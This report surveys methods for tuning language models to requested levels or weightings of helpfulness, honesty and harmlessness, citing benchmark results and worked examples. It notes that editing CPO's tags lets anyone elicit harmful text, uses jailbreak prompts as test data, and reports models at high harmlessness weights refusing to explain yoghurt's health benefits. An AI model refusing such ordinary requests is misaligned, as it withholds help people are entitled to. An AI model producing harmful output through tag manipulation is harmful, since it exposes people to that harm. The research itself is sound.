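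The method was designed to keep the model from learning to avoid good answers, not to produce medium ones. When two answers score 9 and 8, DPO teaches the model to avoid the 8, which is nearly as good. Training on both target scores lets the model still give that answer when asked for an 8. In use, however, the model is asked only for the highest score, 10, and the theoretical guarantee also covers only that request. The benchmark gains over DPO are therefore weak evidence of how well the model would follow a request for a 5.

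Squared and absolute distance behave differently when something else in the reward favours more of the quality. Suppose each extra level earns s points from another source, such as honesty in the example above. With an absolute penalty of λ per level, the best-scoring level stays exactly on target while s is below λ, then jumps to the top of the scale without warning once s exceeds λ. With squared distance, the best-scoring level rises gradually with s and is s/2 levels too high. The invented GPT-4o example used a squared penalty, which is why each extra signal moved the best level by one step.

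### What the Mistral experiment measured

Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The supervised stage used 114,000 examples, including 60,000 ordinary conversations to preserve the model's conversational ability. The preference stage used 120,000 pairs. The helpfulness and honesty ratings came from UltraFeedback. For harmlessness, they used Anthropic's comparisons and built a new dataset, UltraSafety, with 3,000 harmful instructions. Each instruction has a *jailbreak* prompt, designed to make a model ignore its safety training, and four answers.

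They tested helpfulness on MT-Bench and honesty on HaluEval 2.0, a benchmark for factual errors. They tested harmlessness with 200 jailbreak prompts from a public prompt-hacking competition. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10, but the requested scores ran from 1 to 5. If both scales are evenly spaced, a request for 3 corresponds to about 5.5 on GPT-4's scale.

The table shows the average scores for each request. The "plain DPO" model went through the same supervised stage and then ordinary DPO:

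| Requested score | Helpfulness, supervised stage only | Helpfulness, plain DPO | Helpfulness, CPO | Honesty, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.48 | 6.46 | 1.29 | 5.36 |
| 2 | 5.55 | 6.53 | 2.12 | 6.86 |
| 3 | 6.11 | 6.51 | 5.33 | 6.32 |
| 4 | 6.50 | 6.81 | 6.87 | 8.34 |
| 5 | 6.63 | 6.83 | 6.92 | 8.80 |

The supervised model followed the requested score to some extent, with a range of 2.15 points between the lowest and highest settings. Plain DPO reduced that range to 0.37, presumably because its labels favoured the better answer regardless of the tag. CPO widened it to 5.63. Nearly all of the extra range came from the low end, because CPO scored about as well as plain DPO when asked for a 5 but far worse when asked for a 1.

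A request for helpfulness 3 produced an average score of 5.33, very close to 5.5, but the steps between requests are uneven. More than half of CPO's range lies between requests for 2 and 3, and requests for 4 and 5 are indistinguishable. Their scores differ by 0.05, well within the variation between tests, since the same request for a 5 scored 6.92 in this test and 7.11 in the paper's main comparison. The model's ability limits how high the scores can go. The best of the four open models tested for comparison scored only 7.56 for helpfulness, so a request for a 5 amounts to asking for the model's best work.

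Honesty follows the requested score less consistently. In four of the five subject areas, all but open-domain questions, answers scored lower when the model was asked for a 3 than when it was asked for a 2. The rating rubric may be partly responsible, because it gives a 3 to answers that decline to respond, confident answers with minor errors, and hesitant answers with significant mistakes. A model trained on such examples learns several kinds of "3", which don't necessarily fall between a 2 and a 4 on a factuality test.

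Harmlessness has no middle setting because the ratings behind it were either harmful or harmless. On the jailbreak test, CPO scored 7.64 when asked for harmless answers and 1.56 when asked for harmful ones. Plain DPO scored 7.20 and 7.50, so the request made little difference, and its answers were slightly more harmless when it was asked for harmful ones. CPO's wide range shows that harmlessness can be controlled, but it also means that anyone who can edit the tags can make the model produce harmful text. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this risk and advise developers to consider carefully whether to give users full access.

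These are all averages, so the 5.33 could come from a mixture of good and bad answers. In at least one printed example, though, the answer at helpfulness 3 looks middling. Asked for the opening of a story about time travel, the model wrote a plain paragraph of about 60 words at level 3, a livelier one of about 150 at level 4, and an ornate one of about 230 at level 5. But length rises with each level, so the tag may partly control how much the model writes.

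### One request at a time

Asking for a high score on one quality can be costly elsewhere. The next table shows how the same CPO model did on all three tests under each request, with plain DPO, which had no tags, for comparison:

| Request | MT-Bench | HaluEval 2.0 | Jailbreak test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness 5 | 7.11 | 8.30 | 3.37 | 6.26 |
| Honesty 5 | 6.22 | 8.66 | 5.27 | 6.71 |
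| Harmlessness 5 | 4.09 | 6.37 | 7.30 | 5.92 |
| Best result for each test | 7.11 | 8.66 | 7.30 | 7.69 |
| Plain DPO | 5.99 | 8.02 | 5.14 | 6.38 |

With harmlessness at 5, the model resisted jailbreaks well but scored only 4.09 on ordinary questions. Chang and colleagues would call this a side effect, since less helpfulness wasn't part of the request. Perhaps the model learned to associate the harmlessness tag with refusal because so many examples with that tag were dangerous requests.

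Guo and colleagues report an overall score of 7.69 and conclude that CPO outperforms DPO on all three objectives. That score combines the MT-Bench result from the helpfulness request, the HaluEval result from the honesty request, and the jailbreak result from the harmlessness request, and no single request achieves it. When the same request is used for all three evaluations, the averages range from 5.92 to 6.71. Two of these three averages are below plain DPO's 6.38, and the highest only matches Curry-DPO, a baseline that trains on the objectives in separate rounds and needs no tag.

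The combined score would be a fair estimate for a product that could reliably classify a request as a jailbreak attempt and change the tag before answering. Any classification mistakes would lower the score. It is fairer to compare the method with its own supervised stage, because that model was also given a different request for each test. The supervised model scored 6.70, so the distance-based pairs added about one point.

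The obvious alternative is to request all three qualities at once. In one example, the team asked for ways to hide money from law enforcement. With helpfulness and honesty set to 5, the model listed offshore accounts and shell companies. When the team also set harmlessness to 5, the model warned that hiding money was illegal and suggested lawful ways to manage wealth. That is encouraging, but the comparison above doesn't include a model with all three tags, the setting a developer with a single default would want to know about.

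### Rewarding the right class

*MOSLIM* (Zhang, Jiang and Yang, 2025) drops the supervised stage, so a developer can start from an existing chat model. It also replaces the distance with a classification. Its reward model takes a question and an answer without the tag and estimates which level the answer belongs to for each quality. The policy's reward is based on the reward model's score for the *requested* level. Before averaging these scores over the requested qualities, MOSLIM subtracts a running mean from each and divides by a running standard deviation, so that a five-level quality and a two-level one are on a comparable scale.

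When the requested score is 3, CPO's distance reward penalises a response that scores 1 twice as much as one that scores 4. MOSLIM uses a classifier, which treats the scores as categories with no order, so the response that scores 4 gets a higher reward than the one that scores 1 only if the classifier assigns some of its probability to the neighbouring level, 3.

The classifier is also often wrong when the levels are finely divided. The team trained reward models with 7, 57 and 72 billion parameters. With two levels each for helpfulness and honesty, the models identified the intensity correctly 66% to 72% of the time. Accuracy fell to between 47% and 55% with three levels, and to between 29% and 38% with five. GPT-4 did worse than these models, even though it had supplied UltraFeedback's ratings. The prompts or model versions may have differed, but the result suggests that a one-point difference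 on UltraFeedback's scale is hard to reproduce.

The policy still responds to requests. When it was trained with five levels and an online version of DPO, which generates new answers during training, raising the requested helpfulness from 1 to 5 raised the measured score from 2.5 to 3.8. Honesty rose from 2.51 to 3.79, and harmlessness, scored from 0 to 1, rose from 0.72 to 0.77. If the helpfulness and honesty scores use the same five-point scale as the requests, a four-point change in the request changed the measured score by about 1.3 points. CPO changed helpfulness by about 63% of its scale and MOSLIM by about a third, though the tests differ too much for a precise comparison.

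The results at the two ends also show why one accurate result in the middle proves little. If MOSLIM's helpfulness rises evenly between them, a request for 3 produces an average of about 3.15, even though the average misses the lowest request by 1.5 points and the highest by 1.2. A model that ignored the tag and always wrote answers scoring 3 would match the middle request exactly. An evaluator therefore also has to check that the measured level changes with the request.

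MOSLIM seems to handle combined requests better than CPO handled single ones. When asked for maximum helpfulness and harmlessness together, it scored 3.77 for helpfulness and 0.87 for harmlessness. The helpfulness score is almost the same as when the request mentioned only helpfulness.

### Describing the level in words

*Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (Gallego, 2025) replaces the number with a description of the requested level. Gallego wrote detailed rubrics for styles such as absurdist or ornate prose. He gave a rubric to a capable "teacher" model, DeepSeek-R1 or o3-mini, and asked it for a text that would get a low, moderate or extremely high score. The teacher also summarised each rubric and score as a short instruction. For a moderately ornate style, part of the instruction is "Incorporate some descriptive language and a few complex sentences".

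Each pair of texts then appears twice in the DPO data, once with an instruction for a plain style, where the plain text is preferred, and once with an instruction for an ornate style, where the ornate text is preferred. CPO reverses preferences in the same way, but here nobody has to calculate a distance, because the teacher wrote each text for a particular level. The approach needs little data. Four rubrics and three levels produced 900 training examples. Both the model and human readers can also learn from a description what the middle level consists of, which they can't from a "3". But a developer who wants a level between "moderate" and "extremely high" must write another description.

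To test the method, Gallego fine-tuned five models of 4 to 24 billion parameters and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score their texts against the rubrics, from 0 to 100. Accuracy is the share of texts that fell into the requested band, and the rank correlation measures whether texts meant to score higher did so:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Rank correlation before | Rank correlation after |
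|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocinante 12B | 55% | 76% | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 4B | 63% | 77% | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 60% | 83% | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 52% | 78% | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 14B | 68% | 77% | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The improvement is consistent, but the "moderate" target is easy to hit because it covers every score above 40 and up to 92.5, more than half the scale. Texts the teachers wrote without any rubric averaged 80 and 71, already within this range, so a model could get many of the moderate requests right even if it ignored them.

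Gallego also checked how well the teachers hit their targets, but only at the two ends of the scale. Texts meant to score low averaged 14 for DeepSeek-R1 and 23 for o3-mini, and those meant to score extremely high averaged 96 and 98. The paper reports no average for moderate texts, which define the middle of the scale for the student model.

Phi-4's results show that putting texts in the right order and getting each one to the right level are separate skills. Before fine-tuning, its ordering was already almost perfect, with a correlation of 0.92, but nearly a third of its texts fell in the wrong band. Fine-tuning barely changed the ordering but moved more texts into the right band.

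### When the scorer's scale is off

If a scorer ranks two answers correctly but is badly calibrated, a "warmer is better" label will still be right, but a "closer to 3 is better" label can be wrong. Suppose people would rate two answers 2 and 3.5 for warmth, with a target of 3. The second answer is closer and should win. A scorer that rates everything one point too high gives them 3 and 4.5, so the first answer wins. Training then teaches the model to write what people would call a 2 when the prompt asks for a 3. A test that uses the same scorer won't reveal the error.

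Language models used as judges have this fault. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models tended to keep the order of human ratings while distorting their scale. Changing the judge's prompt does not reliably fix this. A prompt that drew attention to what a speaker could have said instead reduced one measure of the distortion from 0.23 to 0.21 for Claude, but increased it from 1.57 to 2.47 for Gemini.

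Another option is to convert the scores afterwards. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) does this for judges that predict a particular user's satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 5. One version shifts a batch of scores so that its average matches the average of the user's past ratings. This would correct the judge in the example above, whose scores were all one point too high, but not a judge whose scores are all too close to the middle of the scale. The other version keeps only the judge's ranking and gives each answer the score at the same rank among the user's past ratings, which also corrects the spread.

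Both conversions assume that the new answers deserve roughly the same ratings as the old ones, which is a dangerous assumption during fine-tuning. If training has made a model much warmer, matching its average score to the old average would hide the change the developer needs to see. It is safer to have people score a fixed set of answers that covers the whole scale, use that set to work out the conversion from judge scores to human scores, and keep the conversion fixed as the model changes.

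GPT-4 provided the helpfulness and honesty ratings used to train CPO's models and also scored their test answers. Guo and colleagues compared GPT-4's scores with those of human annotators on answers to requests for a 5 and found close agreement, with average helpfulness scores of 7.11 and 7.05. GPT-4 scored the answers to requests for a 3 at 5.33, near the middle of the scale, but nobody has checked whether people would also place them there.

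## Training one model that takes the weights as an input

MODPO needs a separate training run for every weight, so a developer who wants eleven settings between pure helpfulness and pure harmlessness must train eleven models. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MO-ODPO, which trains a single model that takes the weights as part of its prompt. A line such as "Helpfulness: 0.7, Harmlessness: 0.3" goes before the user's question, and whoever controls that line can change the balance from one question to the next. The 0.7 is helpfulness's share in a weighted sum, whereas a number in one of CPO's similar-looking tags is a score for the answer to reach.

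### One training step

Training needs a set of prompts and a reward model for each objective. Each step has six parts:

1. Draw a random set of weights that sum to one, to one decimal place, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness.
2. Write the weights in front of a prompt.
3. Generate two answers with the current model.
4. Score both answers on each objective, showing the reward models the original prompt without the weights.
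5. Multiply the scores by the weights and add them up. The answer with the higher total wins.
6. Make one DPO update on this pair, keeping the weights in the prompt.

Suppose answer A scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and answer B scores 0.4 and 0.9. With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, A wins by 0.65 to 0.55. With equal weights, B wins by the same margin. The totals tie at a helpfulness weight of 0.6, so A wins above that weight and B wins below it. The DPO loss uses only which answer wins, so this pair gives the same label at 0.1 as at 0.5. The model can learn to answer differently at 0.4 and 0.5 only from pairs whose winner changes between those two weights.

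A pair carries no information about the weights if one answer is better on both objectives. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, measured how often this happens with answers from a model trained for neither objective. The harmlessness and helpfulness rewards ranked two answers the same way only 26% of the time, so the winner of about three-quarters of the pairs would depend on the weights. For Reddit summaries, with rewards for quality and faithfulness to the post, the figure was 44%, close to the 50% that unrelated scores would give.

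Gupta and colleagues rescaled each reward to run from roughly 0 to 1. Lee and colleagues point out that without this step, the reward that varies most would determine the labels.

### Which weights the model practises

MO-ODPO draws its weights from a *Dirichlet distribution*, which has a parameter α. At α = 1, every combination of weights is equally likely. Smaller values favour the extremes, and larger values favour nearly equal weights. With two objectives and rounding to the nearest tenth, the draws divide like this:

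| α | Weight of 0 or 1 | Weight of 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% | 19% |
| 0.7 | 19% | 24% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | under 0.01% | 66% |

Gupta and colleagues found that a large α, which might seem the best choice for the middle settings, helped on one task and hurt on another. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, a low α produced a model that could write helpful answers or harmless ones but couldn't balance the two, and a higher α fixed this. On TL;DR summaries, a high α made the model write much the same kind of summary regardless of the weights. The best values were 1.0 for the dialogues and 0.7 for the summaries.

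Both failures make sense. A model trained mostly on extreme weights can do well on most of its training examples by distinguishing only large weights from small ones. If most of the weights are near 0.5, the model can do almost as well by ignoring them and always writing the same compromise. The second failure is probably the greater risk when the rewards barely conflict, as on the summaries, because the preferred response then changes in few pairs as the weight moves from 0.4 to 0.6. But Gupta and colleagues found their values of α by trial, and their results give no rule for predicting the right value for a new pair of objectives.

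### The PaLM 2 experiments

Gupta and colleagues trained two small sizes of Google's PaLM 2. They used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness for the dialogues. For the summaries, they used one reward for overall quality and another for whether the post supports the summary's claims. The first reward favours comprehensive summaries and the second favours short ones, so the weight between them partly controls length.

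They generated answers at eleven weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and plotted the average rewards. They compared the results with four baselines. One used reinforcement learning with the same line of weights in the prompt. Another, Rewards-in-Context, wrote expected reward values into the prompt and trained the model to imitate suitable answers. The other two trained a specialist for each objective, by reinforcement learning or by online DPO, and averaged the specialists' parameters, a technique that the next section covers.

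MO-ODPO had a better Pareto front than three of these baselines, on both tasks and at both model sizes. The exception was the average of the online-DPO specialists, which had a wider front, with higher rewards at both ends. Between the ends, its trade-offs were worse than MO-ODPO's because each specialist did badly on the objective it hadn't trained on. A developer who only wants an intermediate setting loses little by using MO-ODPO, but one who also needs the most helpful model possible would do better with a specialist.

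The reward models used to plot these fronts had also supplied the training labels. For a more independent test, Gupta and colleagues had Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a larger Google model, compare 1,000 responses from each method. To win on a prompt, a method had to be better on one quality and at least tie on the other. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3% to 15% higher than the baselines', and the smallest lead was over reinforcement learning with the same prompt line. However, this test used only the weights 0.8 and 0.2, so it did not cover equal weights.

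In one published example, a user asks how to get a job as a bank teller with a fake identity. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, the MO-ODPO model advised against it and listed the risks, and with a weight of 0.2, it declined and mentioned fines and prison. Over the same change in weight, the reinforcement-learning baseline went from advice on writing a fake CV to a flat refusal. MO-ODPO's answers are more sensible, but they change much less between the two settings.

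Longer training spreads the results for different weights further apart. On the summaries, MO-ODPO already had higher rewards than Rewards-in-Context after one pass through the data, but its results at the eleven weight settings were close together until further passes separated them. A developer who watched only average reward might stop training before the model had learned to use the weights.

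Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO on Llama 2 7B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. They searched over learning rates, α and β, but on BeaverTails the results at different weights stayed bunched together even after four passes. They suggest that the starting model matters, because if its two answers don't already differ along both objectives, changing the weight never changes which answer wins. They attribute the problem to their setup rather than to the method, but it is a warning for anyone who plans to use a small model.

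### Using fixed data

*COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) trains a model that takes the weights as an input, without generating new answers. One motivation was Amazon's product search, where different teams and product categories need different balances of objectives, and retraining the ranking model for each balance takes too long. The method works for both ranking and language models.

The data must already contain labels for every objective. At each step, COS-DPO draws weights from a Dirichlet distribution, gives them to the model, and minimises the weighted sum of the separate DPO losses (or of similar losses on ranked lists). For a language model, the weights enter as a mask on learned embeddings placed before the prompt, not as text. Because the model receives the weights as input, it can learn a different response to each set of weights, whereas the random weights in the method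 of Sun and colleagues averaged out because the model did not receive them.

MO-ODPO adds the scores first and gives each pair a single winner. COS-DPO keeps the conflicting labels and weights their losses, so a consistent middle response is possible even on one pair. In the earlier example of adding losses, where answer A has the only helpfulness label and answer B the only harmlessness label, the ideal model gives A this often:

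| Weight on helpfulness | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 0.02% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 99.98% |

At β = 1, equal steps in weight give equal steps in behaviour, but at β = 0.1, almost all of the change happens within a narrow range of weights. Even at β = 1, the weight only changes how often a user gets each answer, and both answers can still be extreme.

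Ren and colleagues say their model would reach the Pareto front at every weight if it had enough capacity and the front were smooth and convex. They also show how to change β after training. For example, a developer can double it by averaging the scores that the original and fine-tuned models give each answer.

### Asking for a direction

An early version of this kind of control is Directional Preference Alignment, which Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*. A user gives a direction in the space of rewards, as a vector of length one. The vector (0.8, −0.6) asks for more helpfulness and less verbosity, and the reward for an answer becomes

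$$R = 0.8\,r_{\text{helpfulness}} - 0.6\,r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

An extra point of verbosity is then worth having only if it brings at least 0.75 points of helpfulness. MO-ODPO's weights can't be negative, so a developer who wanted to include brevity as an objective would need a reward that rises as answers get shorter.

Wang and colleagues draw a prompt and a direction at random, have the model generate several answers, and keep the one with the highest reward for that direction. They fine-tune the model to imitate the answers they kept, then repeat the process with the new model. They use Mistral-7B and score answers with a reward model trained on ratings from HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

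The method uses directions because some combinations of scores are impossible. Nobody can write a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* that scores 10 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity. A direction avoids this problem, since some available answer always has the highest reward along it. But the direction doesn't set the level of either attribute. Whether the vector (0.8, −0.6) leads to a summary of 50 words or 200 depends on how much helpfulness each extra sentence adds. The per-token length penalty had the same limitation.

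### Treating the weights as a target

In *One Model for All* (2026), He, Yang and colleagues present MOC, which also writes the weights into the prompt and maximises the weighted reward using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. MOC adds a penalty if the model's average rewards are too far from the weights, so choosing weights of (0.3, 0.7) also sets a target of about 0.3 and 0.7 for the normalised rewards.

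A small game shows why this helps. A fisherman has 200 turns and can spend each one fishing or gathering wood, with a 50% chance of success. He expects 100 items in total however he divides his time, so the Pareto front is a straight line. With a weight of 0.6 on wood, a weighted sum is highest when he gathers only wood. When agents were trained on weighted sums with weights from 0.1 to 0.9, one objective tended to dominate. Because of the distance penalty, a single MOC agent divided its time roughly as requested at all nine settings.

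With language models, the target is less exact than it appears. MOC normalises each reward as

$$\tilde r = \frac{r - \text{running mean}}{2 \times \text{running standard deviation}} + 1$$

A value of 1 is therefore the average reward so far, 0.5 is one standard deviation below it, and 0 is two below. Equal weights set a target one standard deviation below average on both objectives, while the other half of the training objective pushes both rewards up. The averages change during training, so the level that a given request refers to changes too. The penalty applies only when the squared error exceeds 0.1. A model with normalised rewards of (0.5, 0.5) avoids it for requests of both (0.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3). Any difference between its answers to those two requests must therefore come from the weighted reward.

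He and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on prompts from the Anthropic dialogues at eleven weights. They measured *hypervolume*, the size of the region of outcomes that at least one of a method's points matches or beats on both objectives. For humour against helpfulness, MOC scored 14.2 and Rewards-in-Context scored 6.7. For harmlessness against helpfulness, they scored 10.2 and 9.3. In a further comparison MODPO scored 3.7, but they had trained it at a single weight, so its hypervolume came from only one point.

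They also tested whether the results came out in the right order as the weight rose, using Kendall's tau, which equals 1 for a perfect ordering. MOC and separately trained models scored 1.00 on both pairs of objectives. Rewards-in-Context scored 0.78 and 0.91, so some of its neighbouring settings were in the wrong order. MOC kept its perfect order at randomly chosen weights it hadn't seen in training, but this was a fairly easy test because the training weights were 0.1 apart, so no new weight could be more than 0.05 from one of them.

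### Choosing the training weights adversarially

MOC trains on a fixed grid of weights and MO-ODPO draws from a fixed distribution. Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, changes the distribution as training proceeds. It has a separate α for each objective, so it can favour either end as well as the centre or both extremes, and it starts with every weight equally likely. In each round, MAESTRO:

- draws eight sets of weights, generates an answer for each, and scores the answers;
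- shifts the distribution towards weights with low weighted scores;
- draws 64 more sets from the new distribution and updates the model on them with PPO.

For the shift, MAESTRO scores each answer by its approximate rank among the eight on each objective, so that a reward with a larger numerical range doesn't dominate. The prompt gives the weights as percentages, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and then describes each objective.

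Lee and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and tested it at eleven weights. The table gives each method's weighted reward at the weight where it did worst, averaged over five runs. Higher is better. Bone Soups averages the parameters of models trained on different mixtures of the rewards. Panacea draws the weights from a fixed distribution and feeds them into the model's layers.

| Objectives | MAESTRO | Bone Soups | Panacea | Rewards-in-Context |
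|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless and helpful | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Humorous and helpful | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| Summary quality and faithfulness | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.62 | −0.24 |

The gains on the first two rows are large compared with the variation between runs. On summaries, where the rewards hardly conflict, MAESTRO came third.

Those methods differ in much more than their training weights, so Lee and colleagues isolated the adversary's effect by also training MAESTRO with fixed values of α on the Anthropic dialogues. For harmlessness and helpfulness, concentrating on the centre (α = 5) was the best of three fixed choices, and the adversary improved on it modestly. For humour and helpfulness, α = 5 was the worst of the three, none of the fixed choices covered the whole range, and the adversary helped much more. The weights that earlier methods handled badly were therefore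 not consistently in the middle or at the ends, which agrees with what Gupta and colleagues found when they varied α.

However, a weight can have a low weighted reward without needing more training. Suppose again that a quality has three levels, and that two opposing rewards score them 0, 1, 2 and 2, 1, 0. The best possible model scores 2 at either extreme weight but only 1 at equal weights, where every level scores the same. An adversary that picks the weights with the lowest scores would keep choosing equal weights even though the model couldn't improve there. Measuring the gap between the model's score and the best achievable score at each weight would be better, but finding the best score would take a separate training run per weight, which these methods are meant to avoid.

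MAESTRO's model seems to have learned a general ability to use weights. A model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness covered most of the range between humour and helpfulness when Lee and colleagues changed only the prompt. Its range was four to five times as wide as that of a model given the same prompts but no preference training.

Even when a model follows the weights it is given, a flawed reward model can make a setting useless. At high weights on harmlessness, models trained on the Anthropic dialogues refused to explain the health benefits of yoghurt. The harmlessness reward used in training gave such refusals high scores, while a different harmlessness reward penalised them.

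### Equal steps in weight, unequal steps in behaviour

Separate models trained at evenly spaced weights can end up unevenly spaced along the Pareto front. Putting the weights in the prompt doesn't fix this, and choosing a single winner for each pair can make it worse.

Suppose the three levels have diminishing returns, with rewards of 0, 1.5 and 2 for "more" and 2, 1.5 and 0 for "less". Under MO-ODPO's rule, level 1 wins all its comparisons at weights from 0 to 0.2, level 2 from 0.3 to 0.7, and level 3 from 0.8 to 1. With enough training, a model would give only three distinct responses across the eleven weights. If the rewards were evenly spaced, level 2 would never win both its comparisons, and the response would jump from level 1 to level 3 as the weight passed 0.5.

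The weight at which the answer changes differs between real prompts, so the average over many prompts can change smoothly even if each answer changes abruptly. One of MAESTRO's examples shows a moderate answer, though not one halfway between the extremes. When asked which animals to hunt for fun, the model listed some if the weight on harmlessness was 0. At 0.5, it gave a similar list and added a reminder about local laws and licences. At 1, it refused to answer.

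The usual measures wouldn't detect most of this. Hypervolume doesn't depend on which weight produced which point, so a model that gave its most harmless answers when asked for helpfulness could still have an excellent score. Kendall's tau would detect that reversal, but it doesn't depend on the size of the steps, so it would still be 1 in the earlier example where almost all the change in behaviour came between weights of 0.4 and 0.6. He and colleagues also report the average distance between a method's points, which is higher when the points are widely spread, whether or not they are evenly spaced.

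Lee and colleagues' weighted rewards use the weight that the model received, but they can't identify a moderate answer when several levels have the same total. Gupta and colleagues judged from the plotted fronts that MO-ODPO's points are evenly spaced. SURF, Jiang and colleagues' method for choosing weights, came closer to the right measurement by comparing the gaps between neighbouring models, but those models were trained separately.

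None of these measurements shows that the model produced a requested middle level of the attribute, because a weight of 0.5 doesn't specify a level. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weights can "guide the outcomes but not guarantee them". To find the weight whose answers are closest to a target level, a developer can generate answers at all eleven weights and score the attribute in each answer. This needs no further training, because a single model handles every weight. The developer should consider the individual scores as well as their average when choosing the weight.

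In some cases, changing the weight has little effect on the output. When Lee and colleagues replaced the summary-quality reward with a different reward, MAESTRO produced nearly identical summaries at every weight. Separate models trained for each weight also barely differed, so the cause was the pair of objectives rather than the use of a single model.

### What a single model costs

The saving in training is large. On BeaverTails, Lee and colleagues used these amounts of computing:

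| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| MAESTRO, one model for all weights | 9.0 |
| Averaging two specialists' parameters | 18.5 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 20.4 |
| One reinforcement-learning run for each of eleven weights | 101.9 |

Each of the eleven separate runs took about 9.3 hours, so MAESTRO covered every weight in roughly the time of one run. With two objectives, Gupta and colleagues gave MO-ODPO and the averaged specialists the same total training time. MO-ODPO's savings come after training, because it leaves only one model to store and doesn't have to combine parameters whenever a user changes the weights. That comparison doesn't count the extra runs needed to find a good α. MAESTRO avoids this search but generates a few more answers per round.

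It is less clear how much peak performance a shared model loses. The online-DPO specialists beat MO-ODPO at both ends, but on BeaverTails and the Anthropic dialogues MAESTRO matched or exceeded the fronts of the separately trained models. The KL penalty is one possible cause of a loss. If the weights for two objectives are drawn without favoring either, a shared model trains on each objective at an average weight of one half, while a specialist trains on its objective at full weight. Lee and colleagues prove that a model that ignored its weights would need half the specialist's β to respond as strongly to each objective. A model that uses its weights needs less correction, and they offer the rule only as a compromise. The fronts improved when they lowered β in this way, but the same runs also let the model move further from the reference before an automatic control tightened the penalty,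 so the smaller β may not explain all of the improvement.

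## Setting the level after training

A developer can sometimes adjust a finished model that is too warm, or not warm enough, without training it again. Some methods combine models the developer already has, and others change the model's calculations while it writes an answer.

### Averaging the parameters of two models

In *Rewarded soups* (2023), Rame, Couairon and colleagues start from one pretrained model and fine-tune a separate copy, or specialist, for each reward. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of two specialists, a developer can build a new model with parameters

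$$\theta_\lambda = \lambda\,\theta_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_2$$

The developer tries several values of λ on sample prompts and keeps the best one, with no further training. The new model is the same size as one specialist, so it takes no more compute to run.

Neural networks are nonlinear in their parameters, so there is no obvious reason for averaging them to work, and it doesn't work for networks trained from scratch. Rame and colleagues rely on two hypotheses about models fine-tuned from the same starting point. One is that the averaged model scores at least as well on every reward as the corresponding average of the specialists' scores. The other is that varying λ traces out the Pareto front. They prove that both hold approximately in a simplified case, which is reasonably accurate if fine-tuning changes the parameters only a little.

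The first hypothesis becomes much stronger when the two rewards are opposites. If one specialist's reward is warmth and the other's is minus warmth, the averaged model must be at least as warm as the interpolated level and also no warmer, so its average warmth would follow λ exactly. The language experiments didn't use opposite rewards, so they don't test this prediction.

In those experiments, the team trained LLaMA 7B with reinforcement learning to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. One reward favoured completeness and the other favoured factual accuracy. The averaged models' front had about the same shape as the front from separate runs on weighted rewards. The team also measured the area between each front and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. On news, the area was 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for separate runs. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for averaging and 1.186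 for separate runs.

In later comparisons, averaging performed worse than MODPO on the safety task and worse than MO-ODPO between the ends of the front. The method is therefore weakest in the range that a developer who wants a middle level would use.

### Mixing the outputs of two models

In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024), Liu, Guo and colleagues combine the models' outputs instead of their parameters. Their method needs only the reference model and one tuned model, and they prove that mixing the two models' outputs in the right way is equivalent to changing β.

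Suppose the tuned model π_β is the exact optimum for some reward r and penalty β, so that it multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. Now raise the tuned model's probability to the power λ, raise the reference model's to the power 1 − λ, and multiply. Writing ∝ for "equal up to a factor that is the same for every answer", the result is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1-\lambda}\,\pi_\beta(y\mid x)^{\lambda} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\lambda\,r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

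The right-hand side is the optimum for the same reward with a penalty of β/λ. This *geometric mixture* is the reference model at λ = 0 and the tuned model at λ = 1. Setting λ = 0.5 gives the model that training with 2β would have produced, and λ = 2 gives the model for β/2.

Mixing therefore has the same limitation as β. In the warmth example at the start of this report, no λ raises the share of warm replies much above 47%.

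Mixing the tuned model with the reference model lets a developer weaken a preference that training made too strong, without retraining. If the reference model gives two answers equally often and the tuned model gives the winner 99.9% of the time, the mixture gives the winner 97% of the time at λ = 0.5 and 67% at λ = 0.1. But if the tuned model gives the loser a probability of exactly zero, the mixture does too for every positive λ, because zero to any positive power is zero.

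A geometric mixture is also different from switching at random between the two models. Suppose the reference model mostly answers at level 1 of some quality and the tuned model mostly at level 3:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Tuned model | 1% | 19% | 80% |
| Switching at random | 40.5% | 19% | 40.5% |
| Geometric mixture, λ = 0.5 | 24% | 52% | 24% |

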